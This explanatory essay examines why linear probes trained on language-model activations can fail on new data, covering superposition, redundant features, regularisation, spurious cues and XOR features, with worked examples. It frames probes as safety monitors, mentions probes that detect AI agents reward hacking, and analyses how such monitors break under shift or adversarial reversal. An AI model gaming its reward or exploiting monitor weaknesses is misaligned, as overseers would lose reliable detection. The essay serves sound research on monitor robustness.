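# Why linear probes may generalise poorly when many features carry the concept signal

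## What is a linear probe, and how can a concept be spread over many features?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a neural network's internal activity whether some property holds, such as whether a sentence is true or a user's request is harmful. To train one, researchers run labelled examples through the network without changing it, record the numbers it computes at some intermediate point, and fit a weighted sum of those numbers to the labels. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) traces the method to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. Early studies used probes to find out what information a network's layers hold, and probes now also serve as monitors. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect when an AI agent games the measure that scores it, and reports that they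 generalise well beyond their training data.

Developers train a probe as a monitor on the examples they could collect, then run it on inputs nobody foresaw. Some probes stay almost as accurate on the new inputs, while others fall close to chance. One suspected cause of failure is that evidence for a concept is seldom found in one place inside a network. If many internal features carry some of it, many different weighted sums of those features will fit the training examples equally well, but only some will keep working on other inputs.

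### Activations and features

A transformer, the usual type of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so we can picture it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

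A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. This is looser than it sounds: Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weighed several definitions and leaned, without much attachment, towards counting as a feature any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. More important for probing is how they model the representation. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength:

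x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Under this model, the activation for a French sentence about Lyon would contain some amount of a "French" direction, a "city" direction, and many others.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives evidence against modelling activations as sums of feature directions. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four unrelated tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. This should not happen if a greater strength only meant more of the same feature. However, these experiments concern changing activations, and Hewitt grants that linear probes work well for reading them. Summed directions are a useful approximation here, and nothing below requires more than that.

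### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate, collected in a vector w, and one further number b. Its score for an activation x is

s = w·x + b,

where w·x means: multiply each coordinate by its weight and add up the results. A score above zero counts as "concept present". Geometrically w is a direction, and the score measures how far along that direction the activation lies.

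Take an invented network with only two coordinates, and a truth probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | true | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 |
| Hanoi is in Vietnam | true | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.3 |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.7 |
| Tokyo is in Poland | false | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.9 |

With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies three of the four statements correctly and wrongly accepts the one about Chicago. The usual summary figure, AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Here the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a true and a false statement, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1.0 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and below 0.5 the probe ranks negative examples above positive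 ones more often than not.

There are three standard ways to obtain the weights. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so that a score of 2.0 becomes 0.88, and adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the training labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference of class means needs no fitting, because w is just the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, w = μ₊ − μ₋. Linear discriminant analysis adjusts this difference using the covariance matrix of activations within each class, Σ, which gives w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). This gives less weight to directions along which activations vary widely for reasons unrelated to the concept. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used all three methods on true and false statements and called the last two "mass-mean probing".

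In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) paired each of 500 medical exam questions with its correct answer and one wrong answer, then asked four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct. They recorded the activation at the last token of the question and trained a logistic regression probe on 400 of the questions. The probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.775 on the other 100, which is slightly inflated because they chose the best layer on those same 100. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.488, so the real probe had found some signal related to the labels.

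Those 100 questions came from the same source as the training data, so the test is in-distribution. Test data that differ systematically from the training data are out-of-distribution, or OOD, and a probe's performance on them is called its transfer. Mishra and colleagues deliberately varied how the test data differed. Testing on medical specialties absent from training lowered AUROC by 0.03. Rewriting the questions as patient language, clinical shorthand or internet slang lowered it by about 0.10. Moving to a second exam collection lowered it by 0.12, and moving to a third lowered it by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60. All three collections hold four-option medical exam questions, and the in-distribution result doesn't show which changes do little harm and which one does the most. AUROC also leaves out the choice of probability cutoff, which matters for a working monitor. In one of the models,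 the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on writing style.

### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more properties than that. Elhage and colleagues showed how this is possible by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the networks stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the networks stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

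Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so their directions overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and a readout along one feature's direction registers 0.31 when only the neighbouring feature is present. Interference can be smaller in larger spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent and important features tend to get directions with less interference, while networks pack the rare ones together. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to full-sized models.

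A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network trained on the activations of the first to try to separate them into their component parts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the standard form, in which an encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, f(x) = σ(Wx + b), with σ a simple nonlinear function, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions weighted by the entries of f(x). Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps most entries at zero. Each entry is called an SAE latent, and many latents respond to something a person can name. So instead of a dense probe, which can use every coordinate of the activation, one can train a sparse probe, which uses only a few chosen features, such as a handful of latents.

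However, SAE latents are not the network's own features. A large SAE may split a broad property into several narrower latents. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a single "punctuation" feature becomes separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, and no latent represents punctuation in general. A general latent may also fail to activate on inputs where a more specific one activates instead, which researchers call absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in one sweep, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. A concept that needs twenty latents in an SAE can therefore still correspond to a single direction in the network.

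### Redundant, composite and overlapping signals

When people call the signal for a concept "spread", they may mean any of three situations, and these have different consequences for a probe.

The signal can be redundant, with several features each enough to reveal the same fact. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory system and user instructions, and trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt which one the model would follow. At their best layers, linear discriminant analysis reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, logistic regression 0.92 and the difference of means 0.81, with chance at 0.5. Yet their weight vectors had little in common. The average cosine (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.30 between the two more accurate methods, and 0.07 and 0.02 between each of those and the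 difference of means.

Very different weighted sums can therefore predict the same outcome. It is less certain that the network holds separate copies of the answer, because the covariance correction in linear discriminant analysis can by itself change a probe's direction a lot. Also, a classifier given no activations, only the kinds of instruction in conflict and how the prompt phrased them, scored 0.80. The difference-of-means probe scored barely higher, so it may have picked up little more than the type of conflict.

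When a concept's signal is composite, no single feature amounts to the concept, so a probe has to add up partial cues. Harmful intent is the standard example. In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had assumed it would break down into a few simpler concepts, namely danger, violence, profanity, and phrasing typical of people trying to do harm or trick the model. Each cue can mislead on its own. A novelist's question about poisons involves danger but no bad intent, and a malicious request can be polite. In their experiments, no single SAE latent could fit even the training data, though they could not tell whether the model lacks a unified feature for harmful intent or the SAE had failed to find one.

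Some concepts are probably spread over more features than others. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal features contribute to a probe's direction at each layer. For toxicity, the accurate probes were at the layers where a few strongly active features dominated. This pattern was weaker for truthfulness, which suggests that truthfulness is spread over more features. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing layers.

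Finally, overlap can spread a signal even when the concept has one clean direction of its own. Because dimensions are scarce, other features' directions partly overlap with the concept's, and a probe can improve its training score by turning away from those that are active in the training data. Suppose a probe in the pentagon example should detect feature 1, and that the only interference during training comes from feature 2, its neighbour on one side. Turning the weights 18 degrees away from feature 2 removes that interference and lowers the response to feature 1 only from 1.00 to 0.95. But it also raises the response to feature 5, the neighbour on the other side, from 0.31 to 0.59. The turned probe is therefore better when feature 5 is absent but much worse on data where feature 5 is common.

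### What a probe can learn from its training data

Smith and colleagues divide the patterns that help a probe predict its training labels into three kinds, a division they call a fuzzy intuition. Noise is a pattern that appears only in the training examples, by chance, so it fails even on new examples from the same source. A spurious correlation holds throughout the source, including in held-out test examples, but breaks down in a new distribution. True signal predicts the concept in both the source and the new distribution.

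More data from the same source reduces a probe's reliance on noise, but not on spurious features. In a sample of n examples, the correlation between a feature and the label equals their correlation in the whole source plus a sampling error of roughly 1/√n. Suppose 4,096 independent coordinates have nothing to do with the label. Among 100 examples, the strongest chance correlation will be about 0.4, and a probe will use that coordinate. Among 10,000 examples, the strongest will be about 0.04. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the source itself, so extra examples only make the estimate of that correlation more precise and do not train the probe to ignore the feature.

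Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from one public collection and harmless prompts from another. One of the best single features for telling them apart seemed to respond to question marks, because the harmful prompts were all instructions while the harmless collection included questions. Ten times as many prompts from the same two collections would not have removed this cue, and a probe that relied on it would still have scored well on a held-out test set drawn from them.

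A spurious feature can also be subtler than punctuation, and its correlation with the concept can change sign. In the simple sentences about cities and countries that Marks and Tegmark used, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model assigned to the text, because true sentences are mostly plausible. Adding the word "not" changes the correlation to −0.63, because a false sentence such as "The city of Paris is not in France" still ends on the expected word. Probes they trained only to distinguish likely from unlikely text did well on some sets of true and false statements and worse than chance on others. Negated sentences can help separate truth from plausibility because the two often differ in them, whereas more affirmative sentences about cities cannot.

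Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the data the probe will be used on. If a probe will only be applied to affirmative sentences, plausibility is an adequate signal. The same is true of the partial cues for a composite concept. For example, profanity may be good evidence of harmful intent on one platform but worthless on another.

### Stable readout or local mixture

High accuracy on the data distribution used to train a probe is weak evidence that the network has learned the concept. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden variables through small simulated networks and tried to recover them with a linear readout. At a width of about 100 units, recovery was nearly perfect from both a trained network and one with random, untrained weights. But at a width of 1,024, the variables linearly explained 99 per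 cent of the variation in activations in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, compared with about 20 per cent in the random network.

Ideally, a probe finds a stable readout, meaning a small set of directions that can be recovered from different training samples and still separates the concept in new domains. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) treats stability as obtaining the same probe weights from different training sets, and gives counterexamples in which a linear probe classifies every case correctly without being stable in this sense. For transfer to new domains, *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proposes a simple measure, which is the cosine between the difference of means for squares and circles among red shapes and the same difference among blue shapes. Under mild assumptions, this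 cosine predicts how well a shape probe trained on red shapes will work on blue ones.

Stable weights and good transfer don't always occur together. A probe that relies on question marks would have much the same weights for every fresh sample of the two prompt collections, but would fail outside them. When the signal is redundant, two samples might yield quite different weights that both transfer well. So neither agreement between training runs nor a good test score alone shows that a probe will generalise. A probe that performs well on its original domain may rely on directions that carry the concept into new domains, or on a mixture of true signal, spurious cues and corrections for overlapping features that works only on the data it was fitted to.

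## Which direction does a probe choose when many would fit the training data?

### Why the training data leave the weights open

Training data constrain a probe's weights only through the scores those weights give the training examples. If two weight vectors give each training example the same score, they fit the data equally well, even if they point in completely different directions.

When activations have more coordinates than there are training examples, there are always many probes that fit the data equally well. The medical probe that Mishra and colleagues trained on Llama 3 is a typical case. Their 400 training questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, yield 800 activations of 4,096 numbers. Fixing the score of every example gives 800 linear equations in 4,096 unknown weights. At least 3,296 independent directions are therefore perpendicular to all the training activations,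 and adding any multiple of them to the weights changes no training score. If no activation is an exact linear combination of the others, a probe can also fit any assignment of the 800 labels, including a shuffled one, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the activations hold the concept.

With more examples than coordinates, this exact freedom disappears, but redundant features leave an approximate version of it. The scores from weight vectors w and w′ differ by (w − w′)·x, so the training data distinguish the two only if activations vary along w − w′. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98, and one probe reads only feature 1 while another reads only feature 2. On the training source, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 1 for each score. If the features become independent in a new domain, the standard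 deviation of the difference rises to 1.4.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. It distinguishes this from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate predictor on the training source has to use a cue that will fail elsewhere. Training several predictors helps to tell the problems apart. If the procedure is underspecified, their held-out scores will be similar but their scores on new data will vary, whereas in a structural conflict they all fail in much the same way.

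One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a linear model much like a probe. It predicts the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many of these variants are so strongly correlated that they are almost interchangeable as predictors, so the usual practice is to group them and keep one from each group. Using data from a mostly British population, the researchers built 1,000 predictors that differed only in which variant represented each group. All of them did about equally well on held-out British data. On non-British people, their accuracy varied far more, and a predictor's rank on the British data barely predicted its rank on the non-British data (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 means identical order). The standard rule for picking the variants did no better on the new population than picking them at random.

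D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed produced this scatter in deep networks. A linear probe with a squared-weight penalty has a single best solution, so the seed doesn't matter once the fit has converged. The result depends on the sample and the rule the researcher uses to choose among the many solutions that fit the data.

### What the penalty decides

Without a penalty, logistic regression often has no best solution. If some w separates the two training classes perfectly, multiplying it by ten moves every predicted probability closer to its label, so the fit keeps improving as the weights grow. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step fitting procedure, then slowly turns w towards the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. This is also the direction of the w with the smallest sum of squared weights that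 gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

Adding an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of squared weights, gives a unique answer. Any part of the weight vector w that is perpendicular to all the training activations increases the penalty without improving the fit, so the best w has no such part. But the penalty is unrelated to the concept, and it depends on the units of each coordinate. Doubling a coordinate's values halves the weight needed for the same effect, which cuts the penalty on that weight to a quarter. Rescaling all coordinates to equal variance before training therefore changes the probe's direction.

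How a probe weights redundant features matters most for transfer. Suppose that one core feature and nine spurious ones all equal the label, +1 or −1, throughout the training data. Any ten weights that add up to 1 then classify every example correctly. The sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal, so the L2 probe gives each feature a weight of 0.1. If all nine spurious features reverse in a new domain, they contribute 0.9 in the wrong direction and the core feature contributes only 0.1 in the right one. Every prediction is then wrong, although the core feature still predicts the label perfectly. If only four reverse, the correct contributions outweigh the wrong ones by 0.6 to 0.4, and every prediction is right.

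An L1 penalty, by contrast, is on the sum of absolute weights, which is 1 however the weight is divided among the ten features, as long as no weight is negative. The penalty therefore doesn't favour any of these divisions, and small chance differences in the sample determine which one the probe learns. If one feature happens to be 1 per cent stronger than the rest, it gets all the weight. With ten equal candidates, the L1 probe has a one in ten chance of reading only the core feature and transferring perfectly, and a nine in ten chance of reading only a spurious one. Its transfer depends on what happens to the one feature it selected, whereas an L2 probe's transfer depends on what happens to the correlated features on average.

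*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., 2026) reports this instability in a re-examination of a claim that a few neurons reveal when a language model is giving a false answer. For each of three question-answering datasets, Cavus and colleagues fitted an L1 logistic regression to 348,160 neuron features of the model Gemma 3 4B, and it gave non-zero weights to between four and ten of them. Of the 22 neurons selected across the datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with neurons that the probes had left out. When the researchers resampled the training data and fitted again, two selections shared on average only 45 to 69 per cent of the neurons that appeared in either. At most a quarter of the selected neurons also ranked at the top under an L2 penalty.

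Yet these probes transferred above chance between all three datasets, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87. The probes for biomedical questions and for web questions shared no neurons but still transferred to each other's datasets with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.81. An arbitrary choice does little harm when the whole correlated group keeps its meaning, because any member will work. But the transfer was weaker than the AUROCs suggest. At its default threshold, the probe trained on biomedical questions classified the other two datasets no better than chance.

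The direction a probe finds also depends on the layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed the difference of means for 17 concepts at every layer of 29 models, and split each model's layers into stretches around the points where a concept's two classes were farthest apart. The directions at the start and end of a stretch had a mean cosine of 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have given 0.970. Two researchers who probe the same model for the same concept at different layers should therefore expect different directions, even if they use the same data and method.

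### Why maximum-margin probes use cues they do not need

In the ten-feature example, the spurious features predicted the training labels as well as the core feature did. In other cases, a spurious feature is right only most of the time, while another feature is always right. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that whether a probe then drops the spurious feature depends on how hard the examples are in which that feature is wrong.

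Start with the case where the expectation holds. Measure each feature so that positive values point to the correct label. The core feature always equals 1, while the spurious one equals +1 in most examples and −1 in a few. For every score to reach 1, the weights must satisfy

w_core + w_spur ≥ 1 and w_core − w_spur ≥ 1.

The smallest weights that do so are 1 and 0. The maximum-margin probe ignores the spurious feature, however rare the exceptions are.

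Now suppose the exceptions are easy, with a core value of 3. The second condition becomes 3w_core − w_spur ≥ 1, and weights of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy both conditions. Their squares add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so this is the maximum-margin solution. It gives both features equal weight, even though the core feature alone could separate the classes. A new example with a core value of 0.9 and a reversed spurious feature gets a score of 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, so the probe misclassifies it.

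Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew, and they argue that real data produce it without anyone arranging for easy exceptions. Using features computed from images of handwritten digits, they found that the size of the maximum-margin weights grew with the number of training examples, presumably because larger samples include harder cases. The exceptions are few, so small weights on the core features are enough to classify them, and the spurious feature takes care of the majority. Their theorem expresses this through a ratio ρ, the size of the core weights needed for the exceptions alone divided by the size needed for all examples:

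1 − 2√ρ ≤ w_spur ≤ 1/ρ − 1.

The spurious feature gets a weight of at least 0.8 when ρ is 0.01 and at most about 0.05 when ρ is 0.95, on a scale where the required score is 1.

Counterexamples to a spurious cue have to be about as hard to classify as the rest of the training data. Suppose we add a few harmful questions to the prompts of Smith and colleagues to stop a probe from using question marks as a cue for harmlessness. If those questions are blatantly harmful, the probe can classify them with small weights on harm and still use question marks for the difficult cases.

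Stopping the fit early can also leave weight on a spurious feature. If the core feature always equals 1, as before, and the spurious feature is right in 90 per cent of the examples, the maximum-margin weights are 1 and 0. But the first step of gradient descent increases them in the ratio 1 to 0.8, because the spurious feature's average value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Its share then shrinks extremely slowly, in proportion to one over the logarithm of the training time. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the examples in which the spurious feature was helpful until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Copying examples doesn't change the maximum margin, yet neural networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature.

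They also proved that without either skew, linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature. The proof assumes that the core features predict the label perfectly, and that core and spurious features occupy perpendicular directions. Few concepts have labels clean enough to satisfy the first assumption, and activations in superposition violate the second. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) also points out that maximum-margin classifiers are not guaranteed to avoid spurious features when labels are noisy and features are mixed.

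### When many weak features fail together

So far, the core feature could predict the label alone. If it is noisy, adding weaker features improves accuracy on the training source, and a good fitting procedure will use them.

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and feature j equals s_j·y plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number s_j is the feature's signal-to-noise ratio. The most accurate probe gives each feature a weight proportional to its signal, so we can set w_j = s_j. Its score is then y·Σs_j² plus noise with a standard deviation of √(Σs_j²). In a new domain, feature j keeps a fraction r_j of its signal, where 1 means no change, 0 means that the signal is gone and −1 means that it has reversed. The weights and the noise stay as they were, so the probe is correct with probability

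accuracy = Φ( Σ r_j s_j² / √(Σ s_j²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. A feature's strength enters squared because it affects both the signal and the weight.

Suppose one core feature has s = 2 and 100 weak features each have s = 0.3. Used alone, the core feature gives the right answer 97.7 per cent of the time, and a weak feature does so 62 per cent of the time. The core feature contributes 4 to Σs_j², while the weak features contribute 0.09 each, or 9 in total.

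| New domain | Σ r_j s_j² | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 13 | 99.98% |
| Ten weak features lose their signal | 12.1 | 99.96% |
| The core feature loses its signal | 9 | 99.4% |
| All weak features lose their signal | 4 | 86.6% |
| All weak features reverse | −5 | 8% |

The core feature's weight is almost seven times that of any weak feature, yet the weak features together supply 69 per cent of the separation between the classes. Inspecting the weights would not reveal how much the probe relies on the weak features. When they lose their signal, the probe does worse than the core feature alone, because it still adds up their noise.

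The table also shows the benefit of a signal spread across many features. If the core feature fails, a probe that reads nothing else drops to 50 per cent, while the full probe stays above 99. Losing any ten weak features hardly affects the full probe. The full probe beats the core feature alone as long as the weak features keep, on average, more than 36 per cent of their signal.

Spreading the signal across many weak features protects accuracy if the features fail independently, but is dangerous if they fail together. Suppose each feature has an even chance of losing its signal in a new domain. If the failures are independent, about half of the features survive and accuracy is around 99.1 per cent, with 95 per cent of new domains falling between roughly 98.2 and 99.5. If a single event decides whether all of them fail, accuracy is 99.98 per cent half of the time and 86.6 per cent the other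 half, an average of 93.3, even though each feature is just as reliable as before.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved a closely related result for the case where an adversary causes the failure. Their task has one feature that matches the label 95 per cent of the time and many weak Gaussian features. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99 per cent accuracy. An adversary can reverse them all by shifting each one by twice its small average signal, which brings that accuracy below 1 per cent. Even with unlimited training data, any classifier that is at least 99 per cent accurate on ordinary data is at most 19 per cent accurate under this attack.

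In both examples, a single probe performs best on the training data, so neither is underspecified. Both are structural conflicts in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues. Resolving them requires accepting some loss of accuracy on the training source, and a better rule for choosing among equally good probes would not help.

Natural changes of domain don't necessarily affect all features at once, but some probably affect nearly all of them. Mishra and colleagues' probe did worst on one exam collection, and they suspected the format of the questions. They rewrote 100 of those questions in the style of the training data, but the AUROC remained at 0.56. By elimination, they concluded that the most likely cause was how the exam's authors write wrong answers. If they are right, a change of authors could weaken every feature that reflects how a wrong answer typically looks. A change of medical specialty,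 which keeps the same authors, did the probe little harm.

### Logistic regression or the difference of means

In the Gaussian example, the noise was independent and equally large in every feature, so logistic regression and the difference of means give the same direction. They give different directions when activations vary strongly along a nuisance direction that is unrelated to the label but overlaps with the concept's direction. Marks and Tegmark described this case where the concept is truth. The nuisance averages out of the difference of means, which therefore recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression gives a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which cancels the nuisance. They also proved that for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance Σ and unlimited data, logistic regression gives the same direction as linear discriminant analysis.

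In an invented example of how this affects transfer, the concept moves activations by +1 or −1 along the direction (1, 0). A nuisance feature varies along (0.6, 0.8) with a standard deviation of 1.5, and both coordinates have background noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference of means points along (1, 0). Logistic regression gives weights proportional to (0.68, −0.43), which is 33 degrees away from the concept's direction and almost perpendicular to the nuisance direction.

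| New domain | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as training | 95.0% | 83.4% |
| Nuisance twice as strong | 93.8% | 70.4% |
| Nuisance absent | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Nuisance along (0.6, −0.8) instead | 71.4% | 83.4% |

Logistic regression transfers better than the difference of means if the new domain contains the same nuisances, and its advantage grows as the nuisances get stronger. If they disappear or others replace them, the difference of means transfers better. In the last row, the turn that cancelled the old nuisance makes the probe more sensitive to the new one, as in the pentagon example. Accordingly, in their own tests, Marks and Tegmark applied the covariance correction when the test data came from the training source and left it out when the data came from elsewhere.

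In their tests on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, logistic regression and difference-of-means probes generalised about equally well to other sets of true and false statements. On the 7-billion model, the difference of means did worse. They found a larger gap when they added the probe directions to the model's activations to make it treat false statements as true. In the 13-billion model, with directions from simple sentences about cities, the difference of means achieved 77 per cent of the full effect and logistic regression 13 per cent. This fits the idea that the difference of means lies closer to the direction the model itself uses. But a difference of means computed from likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, achieved 70 per cent, so a strong effect on the output doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

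The results from the medical probes favour the difference of means a little more. Averaged over rewritten questions and four models, its AUROC dropped by 0.075, compared with 0.095 for logistic regression. On clinical shorthand, the style that transferred worst, it beat logistic regression in all four models, by 0.07 on average. Mishra and colleagues blame the L2 penalty, which they say ties logistic regression too closely to the textbook style of the training questions. This explanation is doubtful, because the direction found by logistic regression approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows very large, and the maximum margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero on separable data. The result therefore suggests that the penalty was too weak.

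*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares probes trained on activations reduced to 64 dimensions. Even the smaller dataset had 384 training examples, six times the number of dimensions. Logistic regression and a maximum-margin classifier gave almost identical directions (cosine near 1), while the difference of means had a cosine of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with either. The methods disagree even with this many examples because they use different criteria to choose a direction, so a shortage of data isn't the only cause.

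Changing the dataset changed the direction more than changing the method did. Probes trained on Twitter questions and on Reddit questions had cosines of about 0.2 to 0.4 with each other, yet each reached an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other's data. But when Yao and colleagues compared the top fifth of a dataset as ranked by its own probe and by the transferred one, the two lists often shared less than 20 per cent of their combined examples. The Reddit direction gave higher scores to questions that structure a long argument, and the Twitter direction to short, sharp ones. Rhetorical questions probably have several partial cues, each good enough to transfer moderately well.

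These comparisons become harder to interpret when nuisances correlate with the label, as they usually do in real data. A correlated nuisance doesn't average out, so the difference of means points partly along the nuisance direction. Whether logistic regression does better depends on how much the nuisance varies within each class.

Suppose the nuisance along (0.6, 0.8) now averages 0.5 higher for positive training examples and 0.5 lower for negative ones. If this correlation reverses in a new domain, logistic regression still scores 93 per cent, because the nuisance varies so much that training had largely cancelled it. The difference of means falls to 66 per cent. But the difference of means can hold up better when a cue hardly varies within a class, as when nearly all harmful prompts are instructions. For example, the core feature might average +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and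 an independent cue +0.5 or −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The difference of means then weights the core feature and the cue in the ratio 1 to 0.5, and logistic regression weights them 1 to 8. On the training source, logistic regression scores 98.7 per cent and the difference of means 89.3. If the cue reverses, logistic regression drops to 9 per cent, while the difference of means still scores 77.

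A developer can predict which probe-training method will rely more on a suspected cue by measuring how much the cue varies within each class. Predicting which cues will reverse in a new domain requires knowledge of that domain.

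## Can features that never varied in training mislead a probe?

In 2024 Samuel Marks argued that a feature can ruin a probe even if it has the same value in every training example. This is surprising because, unlike the spurious cues in the previous examples, such a feature can't correlate with the label, so one would expect it not to affect the probe's direction.

Suppose a language model has one direction for whether a statement is true, another for whether it is about geography, and a third for the XOR of the two, which holds when the statement is either true or about geography but not both. In a training set that contains only geography, the XOR holds for every false statement and no true one, so a probe can predict truth perfectly by giving the XOR direction a negative weight. Among statements about chemistry, the XOR holds only for the true ones, so any negative weight the probe learned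 for that direction now pushes it towards the wrong answer.

### How the XOR enters the probe

Marks used "represent" to mean only that some linear probe can read the feature accurately. In this sense, a model that represents a and b also represents "a AND b" and "a OR b". If a and b have perpendicular directions, their four combinations form the corners of a square, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the other three. The positive cases of the XOR are two opposite corners, which no line can separate from the other two. A line can get at most three corners right, or 75 per cent of cases if all four are equally common. Reading the XOR perfectly requires a third direction.

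Let a, b and the XOR, c, each be +1 when they hold and −1 when they don't, and give them perpendicular directions of length 1 with strengths s, r and t:

x = s·a·d_a + r·b·d_b + t·c·d_c.

If b is always −1 in training, c always equals a. The b term is the same in both classes and cancels from the difference of means, which therefore points along s·d_a + t·d_c. The training scores are

±(s² + t²).

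When b changes to +1, c becomes −a, and the scores become

±(s² − t²).

Without noise, the probe transfers perfectly if s exceeds t. If s equals t, every example gets the same score and the probe performs at chance, which is the case Marks started from. If t exceeds s, every prediction is wrong. A maximum-margin probe has the same direction, because its boundary lies halfway between the two training points.

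If we add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 along each direction and set s = 2, the accuracies follow from the formula for many weak features, with one feature kept and one reversed.

| Strength of the XOR, t | Accuracy with b as in training | Accuracy after b changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50% |
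| 3 | 99.98% | 8.3% |

A probe that read only feature a would score 97.7 per cent throughout. As the XOR gets stronger, the full probe scores higher on held-out training data but transfers worse.

In ordinary terms, a model "represents a XOR b" whenever its direction for a changes somewhat with b. Up to a factor of 2, the difference of means for a is s·d_a + t·d_c when b is absent and s·d_a − t·d_c when b is present. The cosine between them is (s² − t²)/(s² + t²). *How are linear representations learned?* uses the same cosine to measure transfer for squares and circles of different colours.

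### Why the extreme version cannot be right

A training set may hold many of a language model's features constant. Suppose k features are constant in training, each has an XOR with a of strength t, and m of them change in the new domain. The scores are then ±(s² + (k − 2m)t²). With s = t = 1 and ten constant features, changing one lowers the score only from 11 to 9. The other nine XORs still push the score toward the right answer, so performance declines gradually as more features change.

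If the model also represents XORs of three, four and more features, all equally strongly, then changing any one constant feature reverses exactly half of the directions that predict a, and the probe falls to chance. Marks pointed out that this contradicts experience, since probes often transfer reasonably well and do worse as the shift gets larger. Twenty features also have about a million such combinations, so models would have to represent far more features than anyone had assumed.

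A theorem of Forster's also implies that a model needs at least 2^(n/2) dimensions to make every XOR of n features linearly readable. The model that Marks tested has 5,120 dimensions, so it could do this for at most 24 features. A language model might still represent most XORs of two features, which is enough to mislead a probe if those XORs are strongly represented.

### The experiments on LLaMA-2

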